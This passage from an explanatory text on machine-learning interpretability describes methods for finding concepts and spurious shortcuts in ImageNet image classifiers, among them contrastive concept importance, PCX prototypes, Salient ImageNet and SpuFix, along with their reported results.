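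The three minor concepts share the remaining 10% of images. Even if the graph covered 1,300 photographs, at most 130 could belong to the pile group, so the 40% figure is less certain than one for the whole class. The figure also does not prove that the concept causes the errors. A photograph of a pile of fruit may be harder to classify, particularly if it contains several kinds and ImageNet allows only one label.

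The 90% also hides close results. If peel texture contributes 3.1 points and the wedge shape 3.0, the image counts entirely towards peel texture.

The same scores help explain mistakes. The network labelled an orange a lemon because of its peel texture, and a cathedral roof a lemon because of its wedge shape. A concept that works well on lemons can therefore still cause errors on other images. Reliability calculated only from photographs of lemons does not count these errors.

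### Why a lemon and not an orange?

Peel texture does not fully explain the result for the orange, because it probably also raises the logit for "orange". *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) addresses this by dividing the difference between two logits among the concepts. Suppose that peel texture adds 5 points to "lemon" and 4.5 to "orange", while a yellowish colour adds 2 to "lemon" and 0.5 to "orange". Peel texture contributes most to the "lemon" logit, but only 0.5 points to the difference, compared with 1.5 for the colour. On a range of ImageNet class pairs, this method revealed behaviour that ordinary importance scores did not capture.

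In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) compare two classes before extracting any concepts. They train a linear classifier to separate activations that support one class from those that support the other. They keep the activations on the first class's side of the boundary, give more weight to those far from it, and factorise the result with NMF.

They tried this on two similar dog breeds, the Alaskan malamute and the Siberian husky, in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Separate explanations of the two breeds both showed mostly dog faces, but when they contrasted the breeds, three of the four malamute concepts showed grass. They then pasted a patch of grass into 128 training images that the network had labelled as huskies. The table gives the average probability of each breed.

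| Patch added | Siberian husky | Alaskan malamute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| Black | 0.143 | 0.071 |
| Grass | 0.117 | 0.100 |
| Dog's tail | 0.162 | 0.155 |

Grass shifted the prediction towards the malamute and a black patch did not, so the network uses grass to tell these breeds apart. But the effect was small, and the husky's probability remained higher on average. A crop of a tail, from another malamute concept, raised the malamute's probability much more.

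Herdt and Otero Baguer also test explanations of single classes. They weight the network's activations by their support for the class, extract four concepts, and find the closest match to each among 11.5 million crops from ImageNet's training images. They then stack the four crops into one picture and check whether the network assigns that picture to the class. In the stricter version, they exclude crops that the network already assigns to the class, and an ordinary ResNet-50 still classifies the stacked picture as intended for 911 of the 1,000 classes.

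An earlier version of the paper reported 710 classes. The revised procedure probably explains much of the increase. The appendix still mentions crops from validation images, which suggests that the earlier search used a much smaller pool with fewer close matches.

For "basketball", the network labelled the four separate crops "jack-o'-lantern", "volleyball", "volleyball" and "horizontal bar", but labelled the combined picture "basketball" with a probability of 0.96. Two of the crops together, a numbered jersey and feet on a hall floor, were enough for a probability of 0.87. This fits the earlier finding about jerseys.

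The result is less surprising given that this network averages its activations over the grid before a linear head, which makes the logits of the combined picture roughly the averages of the four crops' logits. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Crop | Basketball | Volleyball | Jack-o'-lantern | Horizontal bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
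| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

"Basketball" is not the top label for any crop, but it has the highest average score because it scores consistently well across the crops, while the labels that score higher vary. The test shows that the four concepts together are enough to produce the label, but not that the network uses all four to recognise any particular photograph.

### Flagging unusual predictions

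A strategic cluster graph colours each image by its top concept alone. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, use the full list of scores in a method called PCX, short for "prototypical concept-based explanations". They treat each channel as a concept and use LRP to calculate its relevance, meaning how much it contributed to the prediction. They then describe the relevances ν of a class's training images as a mixture of Gaussians, which are bell-shaped distributions:

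p(ν) = λ₁N(ν; μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂N(ν; μ₂, Σ₂) + …

Here μ is the centre of each Gaussian, the covariance matrix Σ describes its spread, and the weights λ add up to one. Each centre is a prototype, and PCX illustrates it with the nearest training image. The prototype represents a whole strategy for recognising the class, unlike a prototypical part in ProtoPNet.

For a new image, log p(ν) measures how typical the prediction is. In an invented example, "flamingo" has two equally common prototypes and two concepts, and each Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1 in both directions.

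| Image | Relevance of red | Relevance of water | log p(ν) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype: close-up | 8 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Prototype: bird in water | 3 | 6 | −2.5 |
| New photograph | 2 | 8 | −5.0 |
| Halfway between the prototypes | 5.5 | 3.5 | −8.1 |

The new photograph is closest to the bird in water, but red contributes 1 point less than usual and water 2 points more. A single Gaussian for the whole class would peak halfway between the two strategies, so its most typical flamingo would match neither.

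To test PCX, Dreyer and colleagues fitted eight prototypes to eight related ImageNet classes, such as kinds of cat, and checked whether new images were assigned to the right one. They also tested how well the likelihood for one class identified images from the other seven, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The ranges cover three networks.

| Basis for the prototypes | Right class | Outlier detection |
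|---|---|---|
| LRP relevances | 56.4–71.3% | 70.9–82.8 |
| Average activations | 24.8–41.6% | 55.8–60.8 |
| Highest activations | 27.5–39.5% | 54.3–57.7 |

Relevances worked much better than activations, partly because a relevance by definition reflects the weights of the class being explained as well as the image. However, prototypes made from the highest activations were more stable when the training images changed, with a similarity of about 99%, compared with 91–96% for relevances.

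In another test, networks trained on birds received images of rooms, landscapes, textures and objects. On the same 50-to-100 scale, PCX averaged 98.0 at separating these from bird photographs, compared with 92.0 for the best of three established methods. A simpler version that measured only the distance to the nearest prototype scored 97.1, so the covariances added little. For networks trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, one of the three methods did slightly better than PCX.

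The covariances are also hard to estimate. The last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 has 512 channels, so a full covariance matrix contains 131,328 different numbers, but a bird species has only about 30 training photographs. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with little data. The user must also choose the number of prototypes. Using more of them separates finer strategies but makes the prototypes less stable.

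PCX detects unusual predictions, so it can flag a correct one and miss one that relies on a shortcut. For "carton", the most characteristic concept of the prototype was a grey Chinese watermark that covers the whole image, so PCX would not flag a prediction for using it. The search for outliers revealed a different shortcut in a group of images of cartons with cats inside, where the network used the cat as evidence of a carton. When more prototypes were used, one of them represented this group.

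The prototypes also revealed errors in ImageNet's labels, such as tigers labelled "tiger cat" and buses labelled "passenger car". PCX failed to flag a blurry photograph from an unrelated collection that a network had classified as "Windsor tie". Many training images for that class are low-resolution, so the network had learned to associate blur with ties.

*Why Does It Look There?* (2026) separates prototypes shared by a whole class from those found in only part of it. It counts a prototype as shared if it occurs in every image of the class, then clusters the images and looks for further prototypes within each cluster. This definition is strict, since a prototype missing from just one atypical or mislabelled image does not count as shared.

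### Searching ImageNet for shortcuts

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi searched many classes for shortcuts. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose channels are easier to interpret than those of an ordinary network. For each class, they multiplied each channel's average activation by its weight in the head and selected the five channels with the highest products. Online workers saw the five images that activated a channel most, with heatmaps and versions that exaggerated the pattern the channel responded to, and judged whether that pattern was part of the object.

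The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 channels to be spurious, affecting 93 of the 232 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", they judged all five channels to be spurious.

Singla and Feizi then added noise to the regions that these channels highlighted, and tested an ordinary ResNet-50. Its accuracy on photographs of the class "drake" was 95.4%. This fell by at least 41.5 points when the noise covered any of the spurious features, such as water, but by at most 4.6 points when the noise covered a core feature, such as the bird's head. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. This criterion is fairly loose, because it can compare the most damaging spurious feature with the least damaging core one. Across all the classes tested, four standard networks lost similar amounts of accuracy whether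 the noise covered spurious or core features.

Such tests show that a network uses the surroundings, but people also use context. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, therefore look for harmful spurious features, which are enough to produce the label without the object. One example is a bird feeder that a network labels "hummingbird". A feeder is visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training images, and part of one in another 15%.

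To find these subgroups, they multiply each activation in the last layer by its weight for the class and apply PCA to the products. In the toy St Bernard network, grass has a weight of 0, so it would disappear before the PCA. The logit is then a constant plus one contribution α for each component:

logit = constant + α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …

For each of the top 128 components, they start with a grey image and adjust it to increase α. They keep the ten components whose images produce the highest probability of the class. If the image for a "hummingbird" component shows a feeder and no bird, the feature is probably harmful. A researcher needed about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 harmful features remained in 233 classes.

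Neuhaus and colleagues compared their results with a later search by Singla and others, which found 630 spurious features in 357 classes. That number is larger partly because the search did not require a feature to produce the label on its own. The search also missed the bird feeder, because its top five channels for "hummingbird" showed similar groups of images.

To confirm their findings with real photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues searched nine million images for ones that contained a feature but not the object. Four networks labelled graffiti as "freight car" and plants as "koala". They also labelled bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class. The researchers kept only images that the networks had misclassified, so these photographs show that the failures occur, but not how often.

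### What changes when researchers remove a shortcut

Finding a shortcut does not make a network more reliable, but it makes a correction possible. Neuhaus and colleagues tested one called SpuFix, which subtracts the positive contributions of spurious components from the logit:

new logit = old logit − Σ max(α, 0)

If a feeder contributes 4 points to a "hummingbird" logit of 9, the new logit is 5. If it contributes −1, the logit stays the same. For other networks, SpuFix looks for directions that vary in the same way across the training images, so it needs no new labels or retraining.

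They measured the effect on 7,500 photographs that show a spurious feature without the object. A score of 1 means that the network always assigns these photographs a lower probability of belonging to the class than it assigns real examples.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
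| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ViT-B, pretrained on a larger ImageNet | 86.0% | 85.9% | 0.917 | 0.925 |

SpuFix changed the networks' behaviour with almost no loss of accuracy. The large gain in the first row is partly expected, because the researchers had selected test photographs with high values of α in that network, and SpuFix removes this contribution. The gains in the other networks are smaller, but they are stronger evidence that the networks share the shortcuts. None of the networks reached a score of 1, so they still rely on these features to some extent.

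Some of the lost accuracy came from test images in which the object is hardly visible. For example, cropping often removes the object from images of "puck" and "balance beam", and the first network had been predicting these labels from the surroundings.

Other corrections involve further training. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared several of these on small image collections with very strong shortcuts. Methods that use explanations generally worked better than the others. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistent. It alters images to change the network's answer and adds the altered images to the training data.

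All the other methods Delzer and Bender tested require labels showing which training images contain the shortcut. They tried to obtain these labels with SpRAy, but it worked poorly for complex features and very small groups of images. If nearly every horse picture had a tag, the few without one would be hard to find as a group, and the validation set would contain too few of them to choose reliably between corrections.
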